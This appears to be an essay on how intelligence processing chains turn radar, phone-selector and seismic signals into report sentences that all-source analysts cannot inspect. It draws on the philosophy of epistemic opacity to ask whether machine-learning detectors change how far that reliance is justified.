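# Intelligence analysts' reliance on signals and measurement processing they cannot inspect, and whether machine-learning detectors change the case

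## How a collected signal becomes a line in an intelligence assessment

All-source intelligence analysts combine reporting from every kind of collection, such as intercepted messages, satellite photographs, informants' accounts and physical measurements, into one finished assessment for a government or military command. They work mostly from reports written by others, many of whom are single-source specialists, who process and report one kind of collection, such as intercepts or seismic records. Much of what these specialists report began as a physical signal that no reader could understand unaided. Machines and people turn that signal into a reported result through a sequence of steps called a processing chain, and the all-source analyst usually sees only the final output.

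This kind of reliance is at least as old as the Second World War. *ELINT*, a once-secret CIA article by Charles Kroger from the first years of the Soviet satellites, dates it to 1940, when British scientists concluded that German bombers were following a radio beam to London. A search aircraft found the beam, technical analysis determined its frequency, and the British jammed it. Many bombs then fell on open country. The machinery in the chain has changed since then, and one of the steps may now be a program that learned its rule from examples.

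### From data to intelligence

The 2013 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (Joint Publication 2-0) sets out who does what in intelligence for the American armed forces. It treats data, information and intelligence as three states of the same material. Raw data from a sensor has little use by itself. It becomes information once someone has processed it into an intelligible form. It becomes intelligence when an analyst relates it to other information and past experience, and draws a conclusion that helps a commander anticipate events or choose between courses of action.

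The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work that moves material through these states into six parts. Intelligence staffs plan what to look for, collect it, process it, analyse it and deliver the result to users, and they evaluate the other five parts throughout. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still described the process in the same six parts. It starts with a question, such as a commander asking whether the enemy will attack within 72 hours. The intelligence staff breaks the question down into things a sensor or a person could observe, such as whether ground crews are loading aircraft at the forward airfields. Collection managers pick the sensors, and collectors obtain the data. Specialists then process the data by decrypting signals, translating documents and taking a first look at imagery, and they report the results. All-source analysts combine those results into an assessment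 for the decision-maker, who may ask for more.

The division of labour between processing and analysis matters most here. According to the Joint Chiefs, specialists from a single discipline do most of the collecting and processing, while all-source analysts do most of the analysis. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) draws the same boundary and warns that the output of processing has not yet had a full all-source assessment. British usage is broader. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, "processing" covers the whole conversion of collected data into intelligence, including the analyst's part. The word is used below in its narrower American sense.

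The Joint Chiefs allow staffs to skip stages of this process, and they want urgent information to reach the commander at the same time as the all-source analyst. Air Force doctrine likewise calls for threat warnings to be broadcast immediately, straight from processing. A pilot who receives such a warning acts before any analyst has compared it with other evidence, so the warning is only as reliable as the processing chain.

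### Signals and measurements

Two of the collection disciplines supply most of the material that passes through such chains. Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, draws on intercepted communications, radar emissions and telemetry, and the Air Force divides it into three corresponding branches. Communications intelligence reveals what people told one another, and through that their plans and their perceptions of an opponent. Electronic intelligence, or ELINT, covers emitters that carry no speech or text, chiefly radars, and reveals their type, location and pattern of use. Foreign instrumentation signature intelligence relies mainly on telemetry, the readings that a missile under test transmits to its engineers, such as speed, flight path and skin temperature. Anyone who intercepts and can decode these readings learns how the missile performs.

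Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) is harder to define. US intelligence agencies made it a formal discipline in 1986. *IC21*, a 1996 staff study by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on the future of those agencies, gives their official definition of MASINT as technically derived intelligence, other than traditional imagery and signals intelligence (SIGINT), that "detects, tracks, identifies, or describes the signatures (distinctive characteristics)" of a fixed or moving target. The definition also covers advanced processing of data from imagery and SIGINT sensors. The sensors it lists include radar, optical, infrared and acoustic equipment, radiation detectors, seismic systems, and systems that sample gases, liquids and solids.

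Processing produces two kinds of data. Metric data are direct measurements of how a target moves, and so of what an aircraft or missile can do. Signature data are measurements precise enough for someone to recognise the same target again. From these, specialists can report the chemical make-up of a factory's exhaust or identify a specific weapon. The House staff compared SIGINT to hearing, imagery to sight, and MASINT to touch, taste and smell.

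They also admitted that the borders are blurred. One participant in the study described MASINT products as what is left of the intelligence once the expected results of collection are removed. That fairly describes part of the work. *Measurement and Signature Intelligence* (1997), an evaluation by the US Department of Defense's Office of the Inspector General, describes specialists who reprocess SIGINT and imagery data that ordinary processing leaves unused. The House staff heard the argument that MASINT should stay separate because disciplines are distinguished by the kind of information specialists extract, whatever sensor they use, which would make processing the defining feature of MASINT.

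The inspectors found that military commanders misunderstood MASINT and did not know which of its resources they could call on. The House staff reported that American systems could by then identify hostile fighter aircraft using MASINT techniques, but hardly anyone knew that the identifications came from MASINT, let alone how they were made.

### Material an analyst can read, and material nobody can

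An all-source analyst can read a translated telephone conversation or examine a photograph of an airfield directly. The analyst lacks the skills of a linguist or photo interpreter and may well misread the conversation or the photograph, but can still notice that a speaker seems to be joking, question a doubtful word, or count the aircraft again. The Joint Chiefs note that captured documents may need only translation before analysts can use them.

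A radar emits a regular series of bursts called a pulse train. A spectrum plots how much energy a material gives off or reflects at each wavelength. Neither contains text that an all-source analyst can reread, and the analyst can draw no conclusion from either until it is processed. Kroger compares the sound of intercepted radar to radio static in a thunderstorm, and recalls that the British ran a wartime "Noise Listening Bureau" to collect it.

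A single official discipline can include both sorts. An analyst can read the words of an intercepted call in translation, but the call also has what staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, call communications externals, which are the characteristics of the signal apart from its content. SIDtoday's *ELINT and TechSIGINT Defined* (2004), an item in the agency's internal newsletter, classes these with radar and telemetry under technical SIGINT. Imagery also includes both sorts. An analyst can see a smoking chimney in a picture, but a specialist has to work out the composition of the smoke from measurements at many wavelengths.

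Decryption shows why the distinction matters for trust. An enciphered message is as opaque as a pulse train until specialists break it, but the resulting plain text is some evidence that they broke it correctly, since a wrong key normally produces gibberish. If a specialist misidentifies a radar, however, the resulting sentence reads as fluently as the correct one would have.

### One radar pulse, hand by hand

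A ground radar searching for aircraft, for example, sends out a short burst of radio energy. Part of the burst bounces off an aircraft and returns, and the delay gives the aircraft's distance. The rest travels on, and a foreign antenna may catch it. The equipment Kroger describes is long obsolete, but his account follows the signal more closely than later doctrine does.

Kroger concedes that an ELINT system cannot collect every signal of interest, so collectors work from a prioritized list of requirements. The antenna also limits what they collect. A fixed antenna with a broad beam covers a wide area but is less sensitive, so it misses distant radars. A narrow beam that sweeps from side to side is more sensitive, but it misses signals that come from one direction while it points in another. The antenna passes any pulse it picks up to the receiver as a faint electrical signal.

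The receiver turns this signal into a form that other equipment can measure and record. Kroger describes two types. The superheterodyne receiver tunes slowly through the frequencies. It detects weak signals and measures their frequency precisely, but it may miss a brief transmission on another frequency. The crystal video receiver takes in a wide band at once, so it searches much faster, but it misses weak signals and measures frequency less precisely. Some radars therefore go unrecorded with either type.

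An operator records the receiver's output on magnetic tape, because a short or complicated signal may end before anyone can evaluate it. A direction finder sometimes adds the bearing the pulse came from, and a small analyser gives a first look at its shape. The next person receives the tape, perhaps with a bearing and some photographs of a screen. Anything the antenna and receiver missed is lost, and nobody who works with the tape later can tell from it that the missing signal existed.

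At a processing centre a single-source specialist, Kroger's "technical analyst", plays the tape back through filters, a counter and an oscilloscope. The specialist isolates the small stretch of interest and measures the radio frequency, the number of pulses per second, the length and shape of each pulse, and the pattern of the radar's antenna. Someone who knows radar can infer a good deal from these measurements. In a simple pulsed set, for example, an echo has to return before the next pulse leaves, or the radar's operator cannot tell which pulse produced it. If *c* is the speed of light and *f* the number of pulses per second, the greatest distance the set can measure without that confusion is *c*/2*f*, or about 500 kilometres at 300 pulses per second. More elaborate radars get round the limit, which is one reason why the inference takes a specialist. The specialist passes on a short row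 of numbers without the waveform.

Those numbers are then compared with the parameters of known radars. Machines have long done some of this work. Kroger reports that "IBM-type equipment" often did the routine analysis that kept track of known radars, while the CIA, which was hunting for new signals, relied on human operators. In 2013 the Joint Chiefs wrote that SIGINT processing was increasingly automated and that the collection systems themselves performed it quickly. When no known radar matches, the NSA newsletter explains, specialists in technical ELINT must study the new emitter until they understand it before anyone can issue ordinary operational reports about it.

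When one does fit, the operational report gives the radar's type, function and location and how often it operates. It may include some parameters of the emission, but it omits the detailed technical characteristics. The Joint Chiefs use this very case as their example of processing, and they present the omission as a service: the analyst escapes "an overwhelming mass of raw ELINT data" and receives "the essential fact". In its barest form that fact is something like: *An early-warning radar of a known type began transmitting from the northern coast on Tuesday night.*

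The all-source analyst receives only that sentence. It leaves out the tape, the measurements and how close the match was, so the analyst cannot tell from it that a second type of radar might have fitted almost as well.

### What the sentence is for, and what stands behind it

The analyst compares the sentence with other evidence, perhaps a photograph of the site or an intercepted order, and writes that the country has extended its radar cover northwards. Many such lines make up the electronic order of battle, which sets out where an opponent's emitters are and how they operate (Bernard, 2009, *Electronic Intelligence (ELINT) at NSA*). According to Station HYPO's *SIGINT Data Processing and Exploitation*, a post on a blog about the history of codebreaking, such compilations of Soviet and Chinese radars were used in the American nuclear strike plan from the 1960s. The crews who would have flown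 the planned routes had no way to check the entries themselves.

Air Force doctrine requires analysts to evaluate each new item for the reliability of its source and, separately, for its credibility. For an informant, the familiar questions are how he came to know, whether he has been right before and what he wants. It is less obvious what to ask about a pulse. To produce the sentence about the northern coast, somebody or something selected a stretch of tape, measured it and judged which radar it resembled, and any of these steps can go wrong even when the recording is perfect. Kroger thought that the machinery removed the problem. He argued that electronic intercept involves no memory and no word of mouth, and that a signal on tape can be reported accurately "even by someone who doesn't understand all that he is doing". He was right about the tape, but his argument does not cover the steps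 that follow.

The Joint Chiefs ask for several kinds of collection so that one can confirm another, partly to guard against deception. A photograph of the radar would support the sentence even if the processing chain had faults. But urgent reports go out before anyone can look for a photograph, and MASINT sensors are often used against targets that, as the House staff point out, imaging and radio-based systems cannot reach. In those cases the analyst has to rely on assurance, meaning the tests, standards, accreditation, records and answerable people that give a user grounds to trust a result without inspecting how it was produced.

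The record of how much of that assurance existed behind the older chains is uneven. That record has a new use because a learned detector can take over the step that identifies the radar. The detector's decision rule comes from fitting examples by machine learning, and no specialist wrote it down. Joint Doctrine Note 1/23, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, already examines machine learning. The analyst would still receive the same sentence about the northern coast. What justified the analyst's reliance on that sentence before, and does the justification extend to the new detector?

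## What it means for a processing chain to be opaque, and to whom

A processing chain is opaque to someone who relies on its result but does not know, or cannot know, how the chain produced it. The same result can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. When an analyst reads that a radar has begun transmitting from the northern coast, the specialist knows which stretch of tape they selected and how closely the measurements fitted a known type, but the analyst does not.

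Philosophers of artificial intelligence mostly hold that a system is opaque only relative to a person. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a property of the relation between the two, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, holds that no computing system is opaque in itself. Zednik's example is a program that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. The clerk who types in the application needs to know what the income field means, while the engineer who maintains the program needs to know which internal variables carry the calculation. An employee in the back office, whose position is close to the all-source analyst's, receives only the estimate and has to decide on the loan.

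Whether a system is opaque also depends on a person's purpose. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, uses the example of neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection between them. Most people call these networks opaque, but some neuroscientists who study vision find them more transparent than a set of written rules, because they work somewhat as the brain does. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find the network and the rules equally opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

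### What a person does not know and what a person cannot know

Most of this literature starts from definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He was writing about scientific computing, where a machine carries out the steps between a theory and its predictions. In his terms, a process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know at *t* all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. His 2004 book used a single term for both conditions.

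The word "all" makes the weaker definition easy to meet. A radar specialist who can defend every measurement but has never seen the receiver's circuit diagram may already meet it, depending on which elements are relevant. Humphreys let the kind of process determine that. For Zednik, an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the output. Durán and Formanek, whose wording Müller quotes, focus on justification instead and call a process opaque to X when X lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all. Their version suits intelligence work better, because an analyst deciding how far to rely on a radar report wants to know how close the second-best match came but does not need the circuit diagram.

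Opacity depends on the time *t*, because X may later learn what X does not know now, and an office can lose knowledge it once had.

The stronger definition depends on what "impossible" means. Humphreys argued that the computations in most simulations are too fast and intricate for any person or team to retrace or grasp in practice. Zednik reads the impossibility as practical, due to limited time, money and computing power, and therefore reducible with better tools of analysis. Humphreys allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate. But that solution would replace the simulation, which would be no easier to follow than before.

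He also distinguished this from the ordinary division of labour in science, in which groups share the work and no one person understands the whole. The older processing chains fit that description well. The engineer who designed the antenna, the operator who made the tape, the technical analyst who measured the pulses and the person who kept the file of known radars each understand a part. Read strictly, Humphreys's definition makes the chain opaque to every one of them, but together they could account for it if their employers let them talk to one another.

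Other philosophers have found Humphreys's account too narrow. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, explains opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Including understanding matters because someone might know every step of a process and still not see why it gave the answer it did. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts following Humphreys's always attribute opacity to a person's limits, such as missing skill, poor practice or human nature itself. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is neither caused by those limits nor affected by them. Opacity can still be defined relative to a person, since a process that is opaque to everybody is opaque to each person. But the objection implies that for some processes neither training nor a security clearance would help.

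### Four sources of opacity

Humphreys's definitions distinguish degrees of ignorance but don't go far into its causes. Jenna Burrell classified opacity by cause in a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms. Facchini and Termine report her three forms as intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the way algorithms operate "at the scale of application". They connect the third form with complexity, which they say depends on a system's size and its format, meaning the type of elements it contains and how they are related. Size and format call for different remedies, so it is better to separate them when discussing processing chains. That gives four sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, size and complexity, and the absence of any explanation a human could follow.

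Intelligence agencies deliberately confine the details of a programme to a compartment, an access list that shuts out even people with a high general clearance. They also hide sources and methods so that a target does not learn what to conceal. The knowledge exists, and an official with the authority could share it quickly. Müller calls the civilian counterpart shallow opacity, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons if it wanted to.

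Lack of expertise takes longer to remedy. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, observe that Burrell was thinking mainly of the ability to read and write code. Code is a small part of the difficulty for an all-source analyst faced with a spectrum or a seismic record. The analyst usually lacks skills in physics or engineering, which the House staff who studied MASINT in 1996 thought military schools could not teach in one or two years.

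A processing chain can be too large or complex to inspect, even for people with the clearance and skill to do so. Suppose a signature library, which stores measured characteristics of known objects, holds 10,000 entries with five measurements each. A program that compares a new signal with every entry makes 50,000 comparisons, which would take a clerk about 70 hours at five seconds each. Nobody will do that for every report, but the clerk would understand each comparison and could check any that an analyst doubted. Large simulations are much harder to inspect. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) attributes their opacity to their having more relevant steps than a human can follow, and quotes the judgement that climate models are to some degree opaque to their developers as well as their users.

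Shortening a calculation would not solve a separate problem, the lack of an explanation that people can follow. The specialist who measured the radar pulse worked with quantities such as frequency and pulse rate, which mean something to anyone who knows radar. Machine-learning researchers call such quantities features, and a network can construct its own. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) warns that these features may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, and that it is hard to tell whether the way they are constructed reflects anything that matters in the field. An engineer could then trace the arithmetic from pulse to label and still be unable to say what about the pulse led the network to label it as one radar rather than another.

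*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between size and inexplicability. A system is opaque *in practice* when it has too many nodes and weights for a competent person to examine, and opaque *in principle* when no human, whether developer or user, is in a position to understand it. According to the paper, systems trained on large datasets are likely to be highly opaque in practice, and often opaque in principle as well. Some learned detectors are exceptions. A decision tree, for instance, is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that a machine can learn from examples, and a specialist can read a short one from top to bottom.

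### A spectral match and two readers

A report might state that the gas above a factory matches the library spectrum of a particular solvent. An all-source analyst without access to the compartment gets only the solvent's name from this report. A physicist with access can also look up the sensor's resolution, see how the specialist removed the background, and check whether another compound in the library absorbs at the same wavelengths.

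These readers differ in both access and skill. If the agency clears the analyst, the secrecy ends but most of the opacity remains, because the analyst cannot judge the plot of peaks and troughs. If the agency instead withdraws the physicist's access, the physicist loses the record but still knows to ask whether other compounds have similar spectra, and will notice if nobody answers. Neither reader would gain much by inspecting the program line by line.

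Clearance and competence are therefore separate remedies for opacity, and an agency that supplies only one may wrongly believe that the analyst can now inspect the chain.

### Undocumented code

A harder case for the four sources is a program that an engineer wrote years ago to correct a sensor's readings. The engineer has retired and left no notes. One line of the program multiplies each reading by 0.83. Everyone in the office has access to the code, several people can read it, and it is a few hundred lines long, but no one knows why the number is 0.83.

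Of the four sources, lack of expertise comes closest to this case, because someone once knew the missing information. Humphreys's definitions handle the case well because they mention time. The program was not opaque to the engineer when it was new. It is opaque to everyone in the office now, but not essentially opaque to any of them, because they can call the engineer or run the program on cases with known answers to work out what the correction does.

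Julian Newman thinks that most opacity in computing is of this sort. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* he argues that the opacity of simulations comes from developers who neglect good software engineering, and has little to do with human limits. Such neglect leaves a "technical debt", work that someone has to do later. Well-built software, on his view, consists of separate modules that people can check and correct. This is a fair diagnosis of the 0.83, but it is less convincing for a trained network, whose developers may document every choice they made and still be unable to document the rule that training produced, because they did not write it.

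Even for ordinary code, the missing explanation sometimes cannot be recovered. The engineer may have picked 0.83 by eye, or fitted it to test readings that someone later threw away. Testing would then show what the number does but not why the engineer chose it, however skilled the staff became. This would be an example for Alvarado's objection that involves no machine learning.

### A network with every weight in public

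A network that sorts radar pulses by type can remain opaque even if its makers publish every weight. Zednik points out that developers usually have the weights, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. Many networks represent abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a person who knew every weight would still not know what explains the output.

A small network with a million weights, each used once per input, needs a million multiplications to classify one pulse. At five seconds each, a person working without sleep would take about 58 days to reach the label that the machine produces in a fraction of a second. The library clerk could say after 70 hours that the signal's pulse rate was closest to that of a certain radar, but the person working through the weights could give no such reason for the label. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's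 similar observation that if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

Publishing the weights does not even end secrecy. Facchini and Termine distinguish the training sample, the procedure that learns from it and the resulting model, and each can be opaque separately. The makers of the radar network might release the model but withhold the recordings they trained it on. An outsider could not then find out whether those recordings covered the northern coast or included any radar of the type now in question.

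The makers of such a network chose its architecture and learning procedure, may know the training data well, and can measure how often it errs on recordings they kept out of training. But they do not know the rule by which it tells one pulse from another, and it is an open question whether they ever could. Zednik discusses techniques that mark the parts of an input that most influenced an output, or that look for units responding to recognisable things. He expects such tools to make some systems transparent but allows that others may stay opaque.

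### What the House staff found in 1996

These examples are invented. The House staff study of 1996 provides evidence about real users of technical intelligence, and the opacity it describes is more basic than any question about weights or spectra. Many people in the intelligence agencies were unsure what MASINT was.

The staff called MASINT the least understood of the collection disciplines and concluded that neither the agencies nor their customers understood it well. Many officials remained confused about it despite the official definition. The most telling example is a working aircraft-identification capability that few people traced to MASINT. The staff added that MASINT collection and analysis had been credited with the shooting down of two Iraqi Mirage fighters carrying Exocet missiles during the Gulf War, but did not explain who gave that credit or on what grounds.

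The staff also found no formal method for measuring what MASINT contributed or whether its products met customers' needs, and they recommended that the agencies develop one. Such a measure would not have been an error rate, because a customer can be satisfied with a report that is wrong. Still, there were no agreed figures on how useful past products had been.

The study was, by its own account, not scientific. Its staff held round-table panels and individual interviews using prepared questions, heard formal presentations, and read briefings, directives and plans, several of them from the Central MASINT Office, which managed the discipline. The participants came from the interagency MASINT committee, the armed services, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the arms-control field, and included former officials. The published study gives no count of how many analysts misunderstood MASINT and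 describes no test of what they knew. Many participants also had a stake in the findings, since people who run a small discipline have reason to say that others fail to appreciate it, and the study went on to recommend a larger Central MASINT Office with more authority.

The finding about measurement is harder to discount, because it reflects poorly on the participants' own field. Defense Department inspectors reported similar misunderstanding among military commanders a year later. The study is fair evidence that many people did not know what MASINT was or what it supplied. It is safe to infer that users also did not know the steps of a particular processing chain, since a pilot who does not know that an identification came from MASINT is unlikely to know how a specialist derived the signature behind it.

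The staff blamed both secrecy and lack of expertise. They wrote that intelligence staffs and users had to break down the security barriers between them, and that this had begun. They recommended courses, a handbook and a videotape to teach people what MASINT could do. Someone who had taken the course would have known when to ask for a spectral analysis but could not have checked one.

All these remedies assume that specialists somewhere understood the work. The staff worried about keeping that expertise, because they thought scientists could not stay proficient through a whole career in government. They suggested that scientists move back and forth between the agencies and the universities. That might well keep their knowledge current, but the person who built a processing step would then quite likely have left by the time anyone questioned it, as in the case of the undocumented code.

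### Understood by someone, or by no one

The most important difference among these cases for judging reliance is whether anyone understands the chain. A chain may be opaque to its user even though one person, or several people together, can explain why it turns a given signal into a given result. Or nobody, including its makers, may be able to explain its decision rule, however much they know about its design and test scores.

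A chain may be opaque to its user because it is secret or because the user lacks expertise, but neither reason shows whether anyone else understands it. A large, complex chain may be only partly understood, since its makers may understand every kind of step and still be unable to follow a full run. If no explanation exists that a person could follow, nobody understands the chain. The age of the equipment is a poor guide to whether anyone understands it, because a specialist can completely understand a short learned decision tree, while nobody alive may understand a correction factor that someone typed in by hand decades ago. Philosophers dispute whether an expert's understanding gives the user any better warrant for relying on the output, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) records for simulations.

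The analyst cannot tell from the report whether the processing is merely secret or whether nobody understands it. If the radar network is classified, its decision rule is both secret and understood by nobody, but the sentence about the northern coast reads as it always did. A colleague cleared for the compartment might find a specialist who can explain the match, or might find only the weights and a table of test results.

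## How three older processing chains work: a phone selector, a radar library and a seismic yield formula

The explanation a specialist could give for a result varies a good deal with the kind of collection. For an intercepted call, the hard part is establishing who was holding the phone. For a radar signal, it is working out which other radars might have sent the same pulse, and for a nuclear test, it is determining what sort of rock lies under a test site thousands of kilometres from the instruments.

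### From a phone number to a named person

A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or an e-mail address, that an agency uses to pick communications out of the traffic it can reach. It usually starts as a lead, such as an unfamiliar number that an analyst finds in a captured phone or that a known courier rings every week. The analyst nominates the number, recording whose it seems to be and what it might reveal. A reviewer checks the reasoning and the legal authority. If the reviewer approves, technicians "task" the selector, which means they add it to the list of identifiers that the collection equipment searches for.

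The equipment then compares the identifiers on passing traffic with the list. This step rarely goes wrong because it only checks whether the digits match. Linguists translate the matching traffic, and a single-source specialist writes a report on it.

The exactness of the match can make the whole chain look more certain than it is. A mobile network identifies a phone by the number people dial, a subscriber identity stored on the removable SIM card, and a serial number built into the handset. A hit shows that traffic carrying one of these identifiers passed the collection point at a certain time. The report is usually about a person, so somebody has to infer which device carried the identifier, who was using the device at that moment, and that user's name.

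Each of these inferences can fail separately. People move SIM cards between handsets, lend phones to relatives or sell them, and phone companies reissue old numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the SIM card is in the expected handset 98 per cent of the time, that the handset's usual owner is then the one using it 90 per cent of the time, and that the agency has the owner's name right in 90 per cent of those cases. Multiplying the three gives about 79 per cent, so about one hit in five would be attached to the wrong person or device, even though the equipment had compared every digit correctly.

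The content of a call can remove much of the uncertainty about who is using the phone. A linguist who hears the speaker answer to his name, or recognises a voice from earlier recordings, has evidence about the user that does not depend on the number. If the agency collects only the phone's location, nothing in the signal shows who is carrying it.

This inference mattered most in the drone strikes that Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald described in The Intercept in February 2014. They reported that American forces had found people for strikes and raids by locating their phones, sometimes with no one on the ground to confirm who was there. Their main source, an unnamed former drone operator, said in effect that the crews were hunting phones and hoping the right man was carrying them. A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that American assessments did not rest on a single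 piece of information. The operator's account is good evidence that the practice existed, but one man's recollection cannot establish how often it led to the wrong person.

An all-source analyst may read that a named man telephoned a certain town on Tuesday. Unless the specialist adds it, the analyst does not see when anyone last confirmed that the man still had the phone, or on what grounds. If the phone has changed hands, the error does not become apparent with time, because the hits continue and each new report seems to add to what the agency knows about the man.

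### A radar that fits two entries

A radar has no number for a computer to match exactly, so a specialist measures a recorded pulse train and compares it with a signature library. Each entry in the library describes one mode, or way of operating, of a known radar. The comparison relies largely on three measurements. Frequency is how fast the radio wave oscillates. The pulse interval is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, so a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second has an interval of 1,000 microseconds. The pulse width is how long each pulse lasts.

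The library has to store a range for each measurement, because two radars of the same type are never quite alike, operators retune them, and receivers measure imperfectly. A new signal matches a mode if all three measurements fall inside that mode's ranges. In the following invented example, modes A and B belong to different radars.

| | New signal | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (GHz) | 9.32 | 9.2–9.4 | 9.3–9.5 |
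| Pulse interval (microseconds) | 1,000 | 980–1,050 | 900–1,010 |
| Pulse width (microseconds) | 0.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.7–1.2 |

The signal fits both radars, as would any signal between 9.3 and 9.4 GHz with an interval of 980 to 1,010 microseconds and a width of 0.7 to 1.0 microseconds. A more precise receiver would not help tell whether the signal came from A or B, because it lies well inside this overlap. If each radar's signals were spread evenly over its ranges, about 13 per cent of the signals from A and 8 per cent of those from B would fall in the overlap.

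A specialist or program that must name one radar needs a further rule, such as choosing the mode whose ranges have midpoints closest to the signal. Mode A's midpoints are 9.3 GHz, 1,015 microseconds and 0.75 microseconds. On all three measurements, the signal lies less than halfway from the midpoint to the edge of the range for mode A and more than halfway for mode B, so under this rule the report names A.

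Another rule takes account of how common each radar is. The overlap contains 13 per cent of A's signals against 8 per cent of B's, which favours A by about 11 to 7. But if the country on the northern coast has three radars of type B for every one of type A, and all transmit equally often, the odds become 11 to 21, and the probability that the signal came from B is about 66 per cent. The two rules therefore give different answers from the same measurements. Both are defensible, but the second depends on a count of radars that is itself intelligence and may be out of date.

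The signal may also have come from neither radar. The library holds only radars that somebody has already recorded and studied, and a new type operating at 9.32 GHz would match A and B just as well. The library's maintainers can narrow the ranges to reduce double matches, but genuine signals near the edges then match nothing.

The specialist can see in a minute that the table shows two fits, and can go back to the tape for something that separates them, such as the antenna's rotation rate. If nothing does, the specialist can report "A or B". If the report names only radar A, the analyst sees none of this. One more line in the report would remove this particular opacity, because everyone involved knows how the match works.

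### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists attached a range of error to their estimates of the size of underground nuclear explosions, which neither of the other two chains provided. Their calculation is also the easiest of the three to follow. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, sets it out step by step.

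An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, and instruments more than 2,000 kilometres away can record it. The first waves to arrive are P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound compresses air. A seismologist measures the largest swing of the trace in the first few seconds, *A*, in millionths of a millimetre, and the time that one cycle of the wave takes, *T*, usually between half a second and a second and a half. The magnitude is

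*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance.

Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a wave ten times larger adds one unit. Magnitudes measured at different stations for the same event typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, which falls to between 0.1 and 0.15 once seismologists correct for the ground under each station. Averaging over many stations reduces the scatter further.

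The next step converts magnitude into yield, the energy that the explosion released, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is 10¹² calories, roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The formula is

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is how much the magnitude grows each time the yield increases tenfold. No theory supplies exact values for them. Seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they know and draw the line that fits best. American seismologists knew the yields of American tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced very few of its own, so their line came from Nevada and the Sahara. The government kept its own values of *a* and *b* secret.

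### Why the same bomb reads differently in Nevada and Kazakhstan

The constants depend on two properties of the ground, and the first is how well the rock around the bomb turns the blast into seismic waves. Industrial explosions show how large this effect can be. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, compared hundreds of chemical blasts of known size, most of them in the former Soviet Union, with the strongest signal that the same charge could produce in hard rock. Mining and construction blasts, which crews usually fire as a series of small delayed charges, typically fell 1.5 to 2 magnitude units short. A formula fitted to single contained explosions would badly underestimate their yields.

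The other property is the condition of the deeper rock that the waves pass through. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the upper mantle beneath the test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal at distant stations if it explodes in Kazakhstan than if it explodes in Nevada.

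Khalturin and his co-authors give published formulas for both places. For explosions in Nevada, fired below the water table and well sealed in, they quote *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, from work that Murphy published in 1981. For Semipalatinsk they quote *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, from Ringdal and colleagues in 1992. Take a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. A seismologist who had only the Nevada formula would work backwards from 6.08:

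log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so *Y* ≈ 470 kilotons.

The mistake here is using a formula outside its tested conditions, the range of places and circumstances for which somebody has measured its error. The instruments were read correctly and the arithmetic is right. A difference of 0.4 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of three.

The usual remedy was to subtract a fixed amount, the bias correction, from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. No single amount is right for every test because the published slopes differ, so the gap between the two lines narrows from 0.53 magnitude units at one kiloton to 0.40 at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the government had chosen its correction for yields near 150 kilotons, and that much larger or smaller tests might need a different one.

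An early clue to the bias came in 1960, when Soviet scientists exploded 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan. Their delegation to the test-ban talks reported that it was seismically equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, would not accept the claim because the delegation had given no confirming details, but Khalturin and colleagues point out that it fits what seismologists now know about the two regions. Five years later the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb, LONGSHOT, under an island off Alaska, where the mantle is also colder than Nevada's. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

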